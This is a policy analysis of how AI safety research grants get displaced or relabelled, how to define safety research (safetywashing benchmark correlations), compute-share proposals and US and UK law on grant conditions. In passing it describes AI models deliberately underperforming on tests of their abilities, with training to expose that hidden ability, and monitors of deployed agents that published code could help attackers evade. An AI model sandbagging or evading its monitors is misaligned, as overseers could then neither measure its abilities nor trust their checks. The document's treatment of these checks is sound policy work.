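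The Chinese scheme was a tax cut, but a safety grant could create the same temptation to relabel spending if it required the recipient to spend a minimum amount of its own money on safety. A company could meet the minimum by reclassifying the engineers who guard its servers, or the staff who handle abusive customers, as safety staff. Relabelling is also easier than displacement because nobody has to change what they are working on.

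### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in how much of its own money the recipient could withdraw. Cascio, Gordon and Reber tested this within a single programme, Title I. In the working-paper version of their study, *Federal Aid and Equality of Educational Opportunity*, the average Southern district raised spending by 46 cents per grant dollar, but districts with little scope to offset the grant raised spending by nearly the full dollar. The formula for additional research predicts this, because a recipient can't cut more than it was already spending.

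Whether a firm is short of money is a separate factor. A firm that has a good project but can't fund it will use a subsidy to do it, whereas a firm that can borrow or raise capital would probably have done it already. This may explain some of the difference between Howell's findings on young companies and Wallsten's on publicly traded ones, although the two studies also differ in period, agency and method.

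Grants seem to displace more of a recipient's own spending when the recipient has time to adjust. Local governments in Gordon's study took two or three years to withdraw their money, perhaps because budgets and tax rates are slow to change. They could also count on the new grant, since the poverty figures used to set it would stay in place for about a decade. By the time of Lee's study, the government was updating those figures every year, which made grants harder to predict and plan around. States had also introduced stricter rules for school budgets, and Lee can't fully separate the two explanations. A safety funder therefore faces a tradeoff, because a long, predictable grant helps a laboratory hire good people but also gives it time to rearrange its own budget.

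Recipients are also more careful to protect spending that people can see. Administrators whose districts lost Title I money told Gordon that popular programmes, such as pre-school, were extremely hard to cut. Some districts protected them by taking money from programmes that fewer people would miss. Lee similarly suggests that districts adjusted their capital budgets because regulators and voters paid less attention to those budgets. A restriction that protects one visible activity may therefore move the cuts elsewhere without reducing them.

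Displacement can happen inside a recipient whose total budget stays the same. Lee describes two earlier studies of large urban districts, which found that schools that qualified for Title I had no significant increase in spending per pupil. The districts had moved other money for disadvantaged pupils away from those schools. A check of only a district's total spending would have missed this, just as a check of only a company's total safety budget would miss a cut to the team that won the grant.

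### What may carry over to AI safety grants

Title I made up about 2% of an average school district's spending, and the cash-rich AI company's invented $50m grant is 2.5% of its $2bn budget, so both recipients have plenty of their own money to withdraw from the funded work. The company can do so more easily because it needs no vote to change its budget and, as Anthropic's transfers suggest, may be able to move staff quickly. Most of a general safety grant to such a company would probably be displaced within a year or two, even if the first-year report is good.

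Some evidence is more encouraging. Firms also show some flypaper behaviour, and the average firm in the studies that Dimos and Pugh collected did not cut its research. A manager who has won a grant for her team may also defend the team's old budget. But the favourable evidence comes mostly from firms for which a subsidy was a meaningful amount of money. Howell's results were weakest among firms that had the least trouble raising funds, and a frontier company has about as little trouble as any firm can. If the official has to choose one study as a warning, Wallsten's is probably the closest match, even though his firms were tiny by comparison.

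A university group is more like the Southern districts that had little to withdraw, or Howell's firms without money for a prototype. If it has no budget for the proposed project, nearly all of the grant should go into additional work. But a department that had planned to give the group a studentship may give it to another group once the grant arrives, much as urban districts moved money away from schools that had won Title I funding. If the other group works on something unrelated to safety, the official has partly funded that work instead. This displacement can't exceed what the university was already giving the group, which may be very little for a new line of research.

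For a small institute that does mostly safety research, the main risk may be that its other donors give less. In Gordon's study, the money that disappeared was local revenue, some of which came from counties and cities that supported the schools. A philanthropist who sees that a government is now paying for an institute could reasonably decide that it no longer needs her money. The harm depends on where that money goes next. If she gives it to another safety group, the total amount of safety research may hardly change, though the institute's accounts would show a sharp fall in private income. The official would have to ask the donor where the money went, because the institute may not know.

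## Defining safety research so that compliance can be judged

Economists could measure displacement in school districts because they could tell money spent on teaching from money spent on other things. An official who funds AI safety research often can't separate it from other work as clearly. Suppose a laboratory wins a grant for safety research and uses it to train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. The chatbot becomes less likely to give dangerous advice and also better at writing code. If the grant agreement doesn't settle whether this training counts as safety research, an auditor can't determine whether the laboratory has diverted the grant. Measuring displacement also requires first deciding which of the laboratory's existing projects count as safety research.

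Applicants also have a reason to stretch the term. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) describes how researchers and companies can present gains in capability as progress on safety. It attributes this to public relations, the wish to appeal to grantmakers, and a habit of treating whatever safety teams publish as safety research. The Chinese firms that relabelled office expenses had to misreport them, but an AI laboratory may not need to misreport anything, since much of its work advances both safety and capability. A vague term is also unfair to honest recipients, who can't tell in advance what the grant allows, and a court may refuse to enforce a condition that gave no clear notice.

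### How closely safety benchmarks track capability

A funder might try to judge compliance using benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. Many benchmarks are presented as measures of safety. Ren and colleagues checked whether the models that do well on these are simply the more capable ones.

They first gave each model a single capability score. They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the results on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results along which the models differ most:

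**capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ**

B is the table of results, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and PC₁ is the list of weights. The capability score captured about 71% of the variation between the models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The general benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, and Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 0.40 as low.

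Some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer, were:

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers of the kind people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
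| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not just repeating the user's own opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

"Safetywashing" found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined largely tracked capability. A developer could raise its scores on those by training a larger model and report the gain as safety progress. On benchmarks where more capable models did worse, a developer that improves its score has probably done something other than scale up.

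The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of property. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds the calibration error to a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Among chat models, the correlation with accuracy on a test of general knowledge was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for the calibration error alone. If a grant agreement required "better calibration" without naming the metric, the recipient could comply by using a bigger model.

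These correlations compare finished models, so they can't show what any particular project did. They can also rise because safety research has succeeded. If all the leading developers adopt the same defence against jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), the most capable models will also be the most robust. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, Ren and colleagues write that TruthfulQA seemed to track capability less closely among weaker models, and they expect sycophancy to follow the same pattern. A list of approved benchmarks could therefore go out of date during a grant.

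Later work has mostly supported the study. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and kept 48 for their main analysis. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour agreed more closely with capability benchmarks than with one another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports early evidence from several agent benchmarks that some risks grow with capability, which fits the negative correlations in the table.

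The two large studies differ somewhat over bias. Ren and colleagues concluded that bias benchmarks generally weren't prone to safetywashing, except for one version of BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social stereotypes. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ behaves more like a test of reasoning than a test of bias. The right answer is often that the passage doesn't give enough information, and a model can miss this through bias or poor reasoning.

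Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks resembled one another when they used the same scoring method, especially when another AI model graded the answers. Some of the correlation between a safety benchmark and a capability benchmark may therefore come from the tests' format. Refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model turns down harmful requests, were an exception to the general pattern. Models that did well on them tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which count how often a model refuses harmless requests. A funder that rewarded only refusals would favour models that refuse too much.

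### Four ways to define the permitted use

An agreement can define safety research by the researcher's purpose, by a list of activities, by the work's measured effect on safety relative to capability, or by whether the recipient publishes the work. Each definition fits poorly with at least one of four kinds of work: training from human feedback, as with the chatbot above; interpretability research; dangerous-capability evaluations, which test, for example, whether a model could help someone build a weapon; and monitoring of deployed agents, which often relies on another model to flag suspicious actions.

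| | Purpose | List of activities | Measured effect | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Arguable either way | All in or all out | Depends on what the feedback teaches | Works fairly well |
| Interpretability | Usually passes | Easy to list | No established benchmark | Works well |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Passes | Easy to list, but may include capability training | A test doesn't improve a model | Too risky to publish in full |
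| Monitoring | Passes, even if routine | Easy to list, but could absorb the whole grant | Depends on the metric | Records contain private data |

Safety research is usually defined by its purpose, as work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. This definition can cover research that nobody foresaw when the parties signed the agreement, but it excludes very little. A company can sincerely say that it trains on human feedback to make its chatbot behave well, even if it also expects to sell more subscriptions. Monitoring passes the test even when the company would have to do it anyway to keep its customers. An auditor would need to interview staff and read internal documents, because hardware logs reveal little about why a company ran a job. A purpose test is probably most useful as a backstop, for the rare case where emails show that a team planned the funded project as product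 development.

A list of activities is much easier to audit. DSIT's standard agreement already works roughly this way, since the recipient may spend the grant only on the activities it has agreed to carry out. But the same activity can serve either purpose. In August 2026 *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggested a way to check whether companies were making their models underperform on tests of their ability to do AI research. The models would be given extra training on AI research tasks to expose any hidden ability. An engineer who only wanted to make a model better at AI research would do much the same thing. A list could deal with this by permitting the training only if the recipient never uses the resulting model for anything but this check.

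Monitoring needs a different limit. The AI Futures Project counts running monitors as a possible use of safety compute, and a company with millions of agents in use could spend almost any grant this way without learning anything new. A careful list would cover developing and testing a monitor but not running it on ordinary traffic. It would also need a procedure for adding new kinds of work, or researchers would be limited to what seemed promising when the ministry wrote the list.

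Under a measured-effect definition, the funder could pay only for work on properties that don't correlate with capability. Human feedback that teaches a model to give more popular answers would fail this test, while feedback that teaches it to resist jailbreaks might pass. Alternatively, the recipient could test the same model before and after the funded work, and count the work as safety research if safety improved much more than capability. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers easily ignore norms such as holding the model constant. A funder can require this comparison more easily than the research community can, because it can write the requirement into the grant agreement.

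Two of the hard cases, interpretability and evaluations of dangerous capabilities, don't fit this definition. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks. An evaluation of dangerous capabilities may lead a developer to withhold a model, but it doesn't make the model safer, so there is no change in the model's safety to measure.

Whether work on monitoring counts as safety research or general capability research can depend on which metric the funder uses. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what agents did and says which were unsafe. It compared 20 models' results with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.71 when the R-Judge score gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when the score measured just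 the share of safe records that the model correctly cleared. The benchmark's headline metric is worse, because a monitor that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models with valid results.

Even a well-chosen benchmark measures harm only indirectly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, points out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it causes. An official would also learn the result only after the recipient had spent the money. If she treated a disappointing result as a breach, researchers would avoid projects that might fail.

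Under a publication test, the official doesn't need to decide what kind of research a project is. This works well for human feedback, which is hardest to classify under the other definitions, and for interpretability, which researchers can often publish without much risk. It works less well for biological weapons tests and monitoring. Publishing every question in a weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and would let developers train their models to pass. Publishing a monitor's code could help an attacker evade it, and its records may contain customers' private data. The funder would have to allow exceptions, and someone would have to judge each one.

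### The AI Futures Project's publication rule

The AI Futures Project has proposed the most detailed version of the publication test, though as a regulation rather than a grant term. Frontier companies would have to devote a minimum share of their compute to transparent safety research, or donate that compute to outside safety non-profits. They would also have to use a minimum share, perhaps 70%, to serve outside customers. If the safety minimum were 25%, at most 5% would remain for capability research.

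The safety minimum would start low and rise:

1. Companies would begin at about 5%, a share small enough that it would be tolerable if they effectively spent all of it on capability research.
2. They would publish the results of every workload on this compute. They would also publish all the code, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
3. Safety researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and would have instructions to make sure that any progress in capability was published.
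4. The government would adjust these rules until the compute seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, and then raise the minimum to around 25%.

The auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work, and wouldn't need to classify it. The AI Futures Project prefers this because it expects most research to mix safety and capability, and companies to know far more about the research than any regulator.

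Requiring publication weakens a company's motive for capability research because the company pays for the compute and its competitors share the benefit. Suppose a company discovers how to train models for 10% less. It could train a stronger model than its rivals for the same money if it kept the method secret, but if it has to publish, its rivals can copy the method and it loses most of that advantage.

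The incentive has limits. The company has to spend the compute on published work, but it may still choose the work that helps it most. Cheaper training, for example, saves it money even after rivals copy the method. The same would be true of a grant, since the compute would be free to the company. A company that is behind may also have few secrets worth protecting. Any published capability research would help every developer, including those abroad. The AI Futures Project itself thinks it less desirable for the United States to publish all AI research on its own than under an international agreement.

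The AI Futures Project concedes that too much transparency could make the safety research less useful. A company might keep its production code and newest algorithms out of any experiment it had to publish. Its researchers would then have to work with older or simpler systems, and their findings might not apply to the models customers use. The proposal therefore allows redactions, but with enough of them outsiders could no longer tell what the company had done.

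The AI Futures Project suggests a competitive alternative in which auditors could check the research privately. They would verify that the compute was going to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by building any capability insights into its frontier models. The government would then adjust the minimum according to that estimate. Researchers could use production code, but the auditors would have to classify the research and put a value on ideas that nobody had yet tried in a frontier model.

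The 5% minimum might not change the amount of safety research much. Anthropic estimated that safety used 6% of its research compute in one week in July, so safety's share of all its compute was smaller, but perhaps not by much. The duty to publish could be the bigger change. A ministry without the power to regulate companies could still attach that duty to a grant by funding a list of activities, requiring publication by default and naming the exceptions in advance.

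### When safety research also advances capability

Estimating the spillover would be difficult, but an economic model suggests that it could be worth the effort. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. A regulator chooses new shares to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The new shares may reduce service to customers by only a limited amount, and they may not delay any advance in capability by more than a year.

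The regulator has to fix the shares before it knows how safety research works. Gan compared 13 possibilities, three of which include a spillover. In those three, if everything else is equal, the speed of capability research is proportional to

**√(x + 0.2s)**

where x is the share of compute in capability research and s is the share in safety research. A unit of safety compute therefore does a fifth as much for capability as a unit of capability compute.

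In the version of the model where customers can use all the compute that capability research eventually frees, the regulator raises safety research to 14.5% and takes all the extra compute from customers. If there is a spillover, this makes capability research about 2% faster. The spillover does little direct harm, raising the probability of catastrophe from 58.1% to 58.7%.

Not knowing about the spillover does more harm. Faster capability research brings customers better models sooner, so a regulator that knew about the spillover could have moved more compute into safety without exceeding its limit on lost service. This could have lowered the probability of catastrophe by a further 5.4 percentage points. The largest missed reduction across the 13 possibilities was 5.9 points. Where there was no spillover, ignorance raised the probability by at most 0.15 points under the same limit on lost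 service, even when safety research was much less productive than the regulator had assumed.

These percentages depend on assumed inputs, so they don't estimate how dangerous AI is. Gan took a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and assumed both how the danger grows with capability and a spillover of 0.2. The AI Futures Project assumes the same ratio in its own projections, where 25% of compute in safety research advances capability as much as another 5% in capability research would. Because both figures are assumptions, their match isn't evidence that 0.2 is right. Gan's regulator can also see exactly how much compute goes to each use, and it learns about the spillover for free. Real auditors would have to pay for a rough estimate, which would be worth less.

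If 0.2 is roughly right, meaning that a dollar of safety research does a fifth as much for capability as a dollar of capability research, spillover is a much smaller problem than displacement for the cash-rich company. Its $50m grant added $5m of safety research and freed as much as $45m for capability research. The spillover from the extra $5m would be worth another $1m of capability research. Even a perfect definition of safety research would not reduce the $45m. For a university group whose $1m grant is wholly additional, the spillover would be worth $200,000 and there would be no displacement, so the choice of project would matter more than the group's other spending.

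## Checking whether the law permits the condition

Once an official has defined safety research, she needs to check whether the law lets her make that definition a condition of a grant. In the United States she has to apply several tests, which courts developed mostly in disputes between the federal government and the states.

A grant term such as "This grant pays only for safety research" is a use restriction, which can prevent only diversion. To target displacement, the grant could say "The recipient may not reduce its own safety spending", a simple form of what American grant law calls maintenance of effort. This requirement is harder to defend because it governs money that the government didn't provide.

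### Whether Congress authorised the term

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to spend federal money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026), an agency can attach a condition to a grant only if Congress has delegated that authority to it. The official therefore starts with the statute that created the grant programme.

The law will usually permit the use restriction. If Congress provided money for AI safety research, the restriction only repeats what Congress decided. If Congress funded AI research in general, the official needs a provision that lets her agency choose among topics, which research agencies commonly have. For the spending floor, she should look for explicit authorization in the statute. If there is none, she may have to rely on a catch-all clause that lets the agency set "other terms and conditions".

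In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered such a clause in *County of King v. Turner*. Judge McKeown (2026) wrote the majority opinion for a three-judge panel. Thirty-one cities, counties and local agencies had challenged conditions that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the Department of Transportation added to already awarded grants in early 2025, following several executive orders. The court upheld most of a preliminary injunction, which blocks the conditions while the case continues, so it decided only that the local governments were likely to win. It relied on the agencies' lack of statutory authority and did not decide whether the conditions also broke the constitutional limits on spending.

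One condition required recipients to certify that they did not operate "any programs" that violated federal anti-discrimination law. The agencies relied on a civil rights statute that covers only programmes receiving federal money. The three judges therefore ruled unanimously that the agencies could require this certification for funded programmes but not for the recipients' other activities.

A court can still block a condition that covers only the grant money. HUD had forbidden recipients to use homelessness grants to promote "gender ideology" or elective abortions, or in a way that "by design or effect" promoted illegal immigration. The majority blocked these conditions too. Congress had listed what the grants could pay for, and HUD's conditions would have excluded some of the work on the list. HUD pointed to a clause that let it set other terms to run the programme in "an effective and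 efficient manner". The majority read this clause together with the seven specific requirements before it, and concluded that it covered only terms that served the programme's own goals.

An agency could make the same mistake with an AI safety grant. Suppose Congress funds safety research without mentioning spillover, and the agency forbids any funded work that makes models more capable. McKeown objected to HUD's conditions partly because they covered the effects of funded projects as well as where the money went. A court might similarly hold that the agency can't exclude safety research that Congress agreed to fund just because it also advances capability, a problem the plain use restriction avoids.

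Neither side of the court firmly supported the spending floor. The majority accepted that an agency may set terms that help a programme produce the results Congress wanted, and an official could argue that a grant produces little if the recipient cuts its own safety research. The homelessness statute also required reports on matching funds, so a term about the recipient's own contribution would not be unusual there. But Judge Patrick Bumatay, who would have allowed HUD's conditions, read the catch-all clause as a power over "grant funds—and only grant funds". His argument that every dollar spent on an unrelated cause is a dollar not spent on housing the homeless is an argument against diverting grant money, and it gives an agency no control over the recipient's own budget.

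Other courts have disagreed about how broadly an agency can read general words. The Congressional Research Service describes a dispute over police grants, for which applicants had to certify compliance with "all other applicable Federal laws". Three appeals courts held that this phrase covered only laws about grants, so the Justice Department could not use it to enforce a statute on sharing immigration information. A fourth held that the department could.

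The safest course is for Congress to write the floor into the statute. Otherwise, it could delegate the decision in broad terms. In 2022 the Supreme Court allowed a vaccination rule for staff at federally funded health facilities because Congress had let the health secretary set requirements he found necessary for patients' health and safety.

### Whether the recipient can tell what it has to do

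If the agency has authority, the official checks the condition against the constitutional limits in South Dakota v. Dole (1987). In that case, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court said that the spending must serve the general welfare, a judgment courts leave almost entirely to Congress. The condition must also be clear, relate to the purpose of the spending and not conflict with another part of the Constitution, and the financial pressure to accept it must not amount to compulsion.

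The requirement of clear notice comes from Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman (1981). Congress had passed a statute giving states money for services to people with developmental disabilities, and declared in its findings that these people had a right to "appropriate treatment" in the least restrictive setting. The Court held that accepting the money did not oblige states to provide such treatment. It compared a conditional grant to a contract, which a state can knowingly accept only if it can tell what the contract requires.

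Private recipients can rely on this rule too. In 2022 the Court held that a physiotherapy provider that accepted federal health money was not liable for emotional distress damages, because it had no clear notice that it might have to pay them.

The use restriction makes clear that the grant has a limited purpose, but the recipient may still not know what counts as safety research. A list of permitted activities would help, and the agency could probably add to it later, because additions give the recipient more freedom. It would be riskier for the agency to decide after signature what the original words excluded. In the HUD case, recipients had to check people's immigration status with a federal system or an "equivalent" that the government approved. McKeown concluded that the recipients could not knowingly accept an obligation that depended on future approval.

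The spending floor in the sample term is less clear because it doesn't give a baseline. Suppose the company that spends $200m a year on safety had planned to spend $260m next year, but wins the grant and spends $220m of its own money. That is less than it planned but more than it spent the year before, so whether it met the floor depends on which baseline applies. Congress left a similar gap in its pandemic aid to the states.

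### The tax-offset cases

The American Rescue Plan Act of 2021 gave states nearly $200 billion to help them recover from the pandemic. Judge Elrod (2024) explained in Texas v. Yellen that states had to agree not to use the money to "directly or indirectly offset" reductions in tax revenue. The condition was meant to stop states from using federal aid to replace revenue lost through tax cuts. A spending floor would similarly stop a laboratory from using a grant to replace money it had cut from its safety budget.

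Ohio argued that because money is fungible, the condition had no limit. Any federal money frees some of the state's own money, so it helps pay for any tax cut the state might make. On this reading, Ohio could not cut any tax without breaking the condition, and Congress had taken control of the state's tax policy.

Dorf, in *The Role of Fungibility in the Spending Clause Challenge*, replied that fungibility supports the condition, contrary to Ohio's argument. Even people who want strict limits on conditional spending generally accept that Congress can tell recipients how to spend the money it gives them. Suppose a state spends its aid on vaccinations, keeps its total vaccination budget at the old, inadequate level, and says it paid for a tax cut with other money. Because money is fungible, the state has in substance spent the aid on the tax cut. Dorf therefore regarded the condition as an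 ordinary limit on the use of federal money.

His reasoning would support a spending floor, but only up to the size of the grant. If the company receives $50m and cuts its own safety spending by $80m, the grant can have replaced at most $50m of the cut. An official would need a different justification to penalise the company for the other $30m.

The Sixth Circuit did not rule on this argument in Ohio's case because it held that later Treasury rules had made the dispute moot. Three appeals courts then ruled against the condition in cases brought by other states, but for a narrower reason than Ohio's. The Congressional Research Service reports that all three found the condition ambiguous because Congress had not defined an indirect offset or set a baseline for measuring a fall in revenue.

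Thirteen states brought one of these cases, West Virginia v. Department of the Treasury, according to Justia's *State of West Virginia, et al v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2023). The Eleventh Circuit held that states could not determine what the condition required, and thought the fungibility of money made the problem worse. It did not rule on whether the condition was coercive. According to the Tax Foundation, the Fifth Circuit in the Texas case rejected a lower court's view that the clause banned all tax cuts, but still ruled for the states.

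The Treasury had tried to clarify the condition. Thomson Reuters describes an interim rule of May 2021 that recognised that money is fungible and set out a framework for applying the clause. The rule used a state's 2019 revenue, adjusted for inflation, as the baseline. The three courts disagreed about whether an agency could repair the statute in this way:

- The Fifth Circuit held that regulations can't cure an ambiguity in a statute.
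- The Eleventh Circuit accepted that regulations can sometimes fill gaps, but held that Congress had not given the Treasury an ascertainable condition to clarify.
- The Sixth Circuit held that Congress itself had to be clear because the condition affected taxation, a core part of state sovereignty.

The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement. According to Law360's *State of Texas v. Yellen*, the Treasury chose not to ask the Court to review the Eleventh Circuit's ruling.

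An AI company could not use the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, because it has no sovereignty to protect, but it could try the Fifth Circuit's. If a statute required recipients only to "maintain their effort", a company in Texas could argue that the agency had no power to set the baseline that the statute left out. Congress could avoid this by setting the baseline itself, or by telling the agency to write a dollar figure into each agreement before the recipient signs. A promise to spend at least $200m a year of the company's own money on listed activities would be much harder to dispute.

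The official also has to make sure the right organisation signs the grant agreement. In Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety (2026), a prisoner sought damages from two prison officials personally for violating a federal law on religious exercise. The Supreme Court rejected his claim because the state had accepted the federal money and its conditions, but the officials had not. A similar problem could arise if an agency funds a company's research subsidiary and the parent company cuts safety spending elsewhere. The parent could argue that it never agreed to a minimum level of safety spending.

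### Whether the term relates to the grant's purpose

The requirement that a condition relate to the grant's purpose is easier to meet. In Dole, the Supreme Court accepted the drinking age as a condition of highway funding because both concerned safe travel between states. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court has never struck down a spending condition for being unrelated to the grant's purpose. Lower courts have mostly objected to conditions that agencies attached without regard to what a grant was for, such as immigration conditions on money for dam safety. A condition that sets a minimum for safety spending clearly relates to a grant for safety research.

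Fungibility helps the official with this test because it explains why the recipient's own budget affects what the grant achieves. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in Sabri v. United States (2004). Prosecutors accused Basim Sabri, a property developer, of offering bribes to a Minneapolis city councillor. The federal statute covered bribery in local governments and other organisations that received more than $10,000 a year in federal money, even if the bribe had nothing to do with that money. The Court upheld the statute, reasoning that because money is fungible, corruption in one part of a city's budget can drain value that a federal grant adds in another. Congress therefore did not have to trace each federal dollar.

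The Court extended this idea beyond federal funding in Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010). The plaintiffs wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, to resolve disputes peacefully through international law. The Court held that Congress could make this a crime, partly because help with lawful activities can free an organisation's other resources for violence. A safety grant can likewise free a laboratory's own compute for capability research, but the Court was considering national security and gave the government's judgment considerable weight.

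These decisions can be reconciled with the tax-offset cases. In Sabri and Holder, fungibility explained why Congress needed a broad rule, and Congress had defined the crimes in some detail. In the tax-offset cases, fungibility made an unclear condition less clear, because almost any saving could count as an indirect use of federal aid. An official can therefore use fungibility to justify a spending floor, but she still has to state exactly what the floor is.

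### Whether the offer is coercive

The Supreme Court has struck down only one funding condition as coercive, in National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius (2012). States that refused to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, risked losing all their existing Medicaid money, which made up more than a tenth of most states' revenue. The highway money at stake in Dole was less than half of one per cent of South Dakota's budget.

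The limit may not protect private recipients. It is meant to stop Congress from commanding state governments, whereas Congress can often regulate companies directly. The Congressional Research Service describes a case in which care homes complained that they depended on federal health programmes. A district court said they had chosen to participate. The Eighth Circuit appeared to agree that the limit concerned states, but did not decide the point. The company in the example would have a weak claim anyway, because its grant is a small part of its budget and it can refuse the money.

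A state university would have a better claim, though probably not over a single safety grant. Louisiana State University lost when just under 10% of its funding was at stake. But in 2025 a federal court in California found strong similarities between the Medicaid case and that of a public university which relied on federal money for more than half of its research and nearly a third of its operating budget. An agency should therefore avoid threatening all of a university's federal funding over a breach of the floor in one grant.

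Some courts doubt that the coercion test applies to limits on how recipients use federal money, which would make the use restriction safe from a coercion challenge. Mayhew v. Burwell (2014) gives the spending floor some support. In that case, the First Circuit upheld a maintenance-of-effort provision in the Affordable Care Act because it did not create a new programme. But the provision required states to keep their Medicaid eligibility rules for children, not to keep spending a particular sum.

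### Whether the term controls speech outside the grant

Dole also forbids Congress from paying a recipient to violate the Constitution. For example, Congress could not fund state prisons on condition that they inflict cruel and unusual punishments. This rule matters little to a private laboratory, because most constitutional limits bind only governments. But the laboratory has its own constitutional rights, and a related doctrine stops the government from using grants to burden them. Free speech is the right most likely to matter to researchers.

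The Supreme Court explained the distinction in Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2013). The government can define the programme it is paying for, even if that limits what the recipient says within the programme, but it generally can't use the money to control what the recipient says outside it. Congress had required organisations funded to fight HIV and AIDS abroad to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution and sex trafficking. The Court struck this down because an organisation can't hold a belief only while it is spending federal money. The government allowed recipients to work with separate affiliates that had no such policy, but this didn't solve the problem because a recipient would look hypocritical if it expressed the government's view while its affiliate expressed another.

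Two earlier cases concerned whether recipients could keep funded and unfunded speech apart. In FCC v. League of Women Voters (1984), Congress had banned editorials on any public broadcasting station that received certain federal grants. Even a station that got only 1% of its income from the grants could not use its other money to broadcast editorials. The Court struck down the ban, but suggested that Congress could have restricted only federally funded activities by letting stations set up affiliates to broadcast editorials with private money. In Rust v. Sullivan (1991), the Court upheld rules that barred federally funded family planning projects from offering abortion counselling or referrals. Recipients could still use other money to offer these services, as long as they kept them physically and financially separate from the funded project.

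The use restriction is permissible because it resembles the rules the Supreme Court upheld in *Rust v. Sullivan*. A laboratory can't use the grant for capability research, but it can do and publish as much of that research as it likes with its own money.

The spending floor only weakly resembles the ban on editorials. Both control what a recipient does outside the funded project, but the floor requires spending and doesn't prescribe an opinion. A company has no obvious constitutional right to cut its safety budget after promising not to. It could argue that research is expressive and that the government is making it produce more of one kind, but it would still be free to choose its conclusions. Requiring the company to declare that advanced AI might cause human extinction, or to stop criticising AI regulation, would carry a much greater legal risk.

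Keeping the funded work separate makes a condition legally safer but does not prevent displacement. If an agency funded a company's separate non-profit laboratory and restricted everything the laboratory did, the company could still close its own safety team.

A duty to publish is probably lawful if it covers only the research that the grant pays for. The government can choose to fund public knowledge, just as it can fund family planning without abortion counselling. The American National Institutes of Health already requires recipients of its research grants to make their peer-reviewed papers freely available. The agreement should list what the recipient has to release, so that the recipient has clear notice.

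A duty to publish all of a company's safety research would be more doubtful, because it would compel speech about work the government had not funded. The AI Futures Project's proposed publication rule would raise this issue if an agency made it a grant term and applied it to research done on the company's own compute. The agency could reply that, unlike the policy on prostitution, the rule would require facts rather than agreement with a viewpoint. It could also say that unpublished work is easy to relabel as safety research. But Alliance for Open Society International gives the company a serious argument, so asking for a confidential report to an auditor would be safer.

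In Stanford University v. Sullivan (1991), a federal district court struck down a contract term that required researchers on an artificial heart project to get government approval before publishing preliminary findings. To keep dangerous findings secret, an agreement for testing whether models can help someone build a weapon should therefore name the specific information that the laboratory must withhold, instead of giving an official a general veto over its papers.

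### Where British bodies get the power

Parliament can fund whatever it chooses and let ministers set the terms, so British public bodies don't have to pass the Dole tests. A department needs money that Parliament has approved, and for a lasting programme it normally also needs a statutory power to spend it. For example, the Science and Technology Act 1965 lets ministers support scientific research, and ARIA gets its powers from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022. Ministers can also make agreements under the Crown's common-law powers, much as a private person can. A power to give grants normally includes a power to attach conditions, so DSIT could probably put either sample term in an agreement.

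Courts can set aside a condition if the public body exceeded its powers, acted irrationally or for an improper purpose, or infringed human rights such as freedom of expression. A use restriction or a clearly written spending floor would probably pass these tests.

British subsidy law deals with displacement more directly than any of the American tests. If a grant counts as a subsidy, the Subsidy Control Act 2022 generally requires the public body to assess it against a set of principles before awarding it. One principle is that a subsidy should not normally cover costs the recipient would have funded anyway. Before giving a frontier company a large safety grant, an official would therefore have to consider what the company would spend on safety without it, and a spending floor could help justify the award. The principles don't apply to small subsidies within the £315,000 limit, and a grant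 for a university's non-commercial research may not be a subsidy at all.

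## Writing terms that also cover the recipient's own spending

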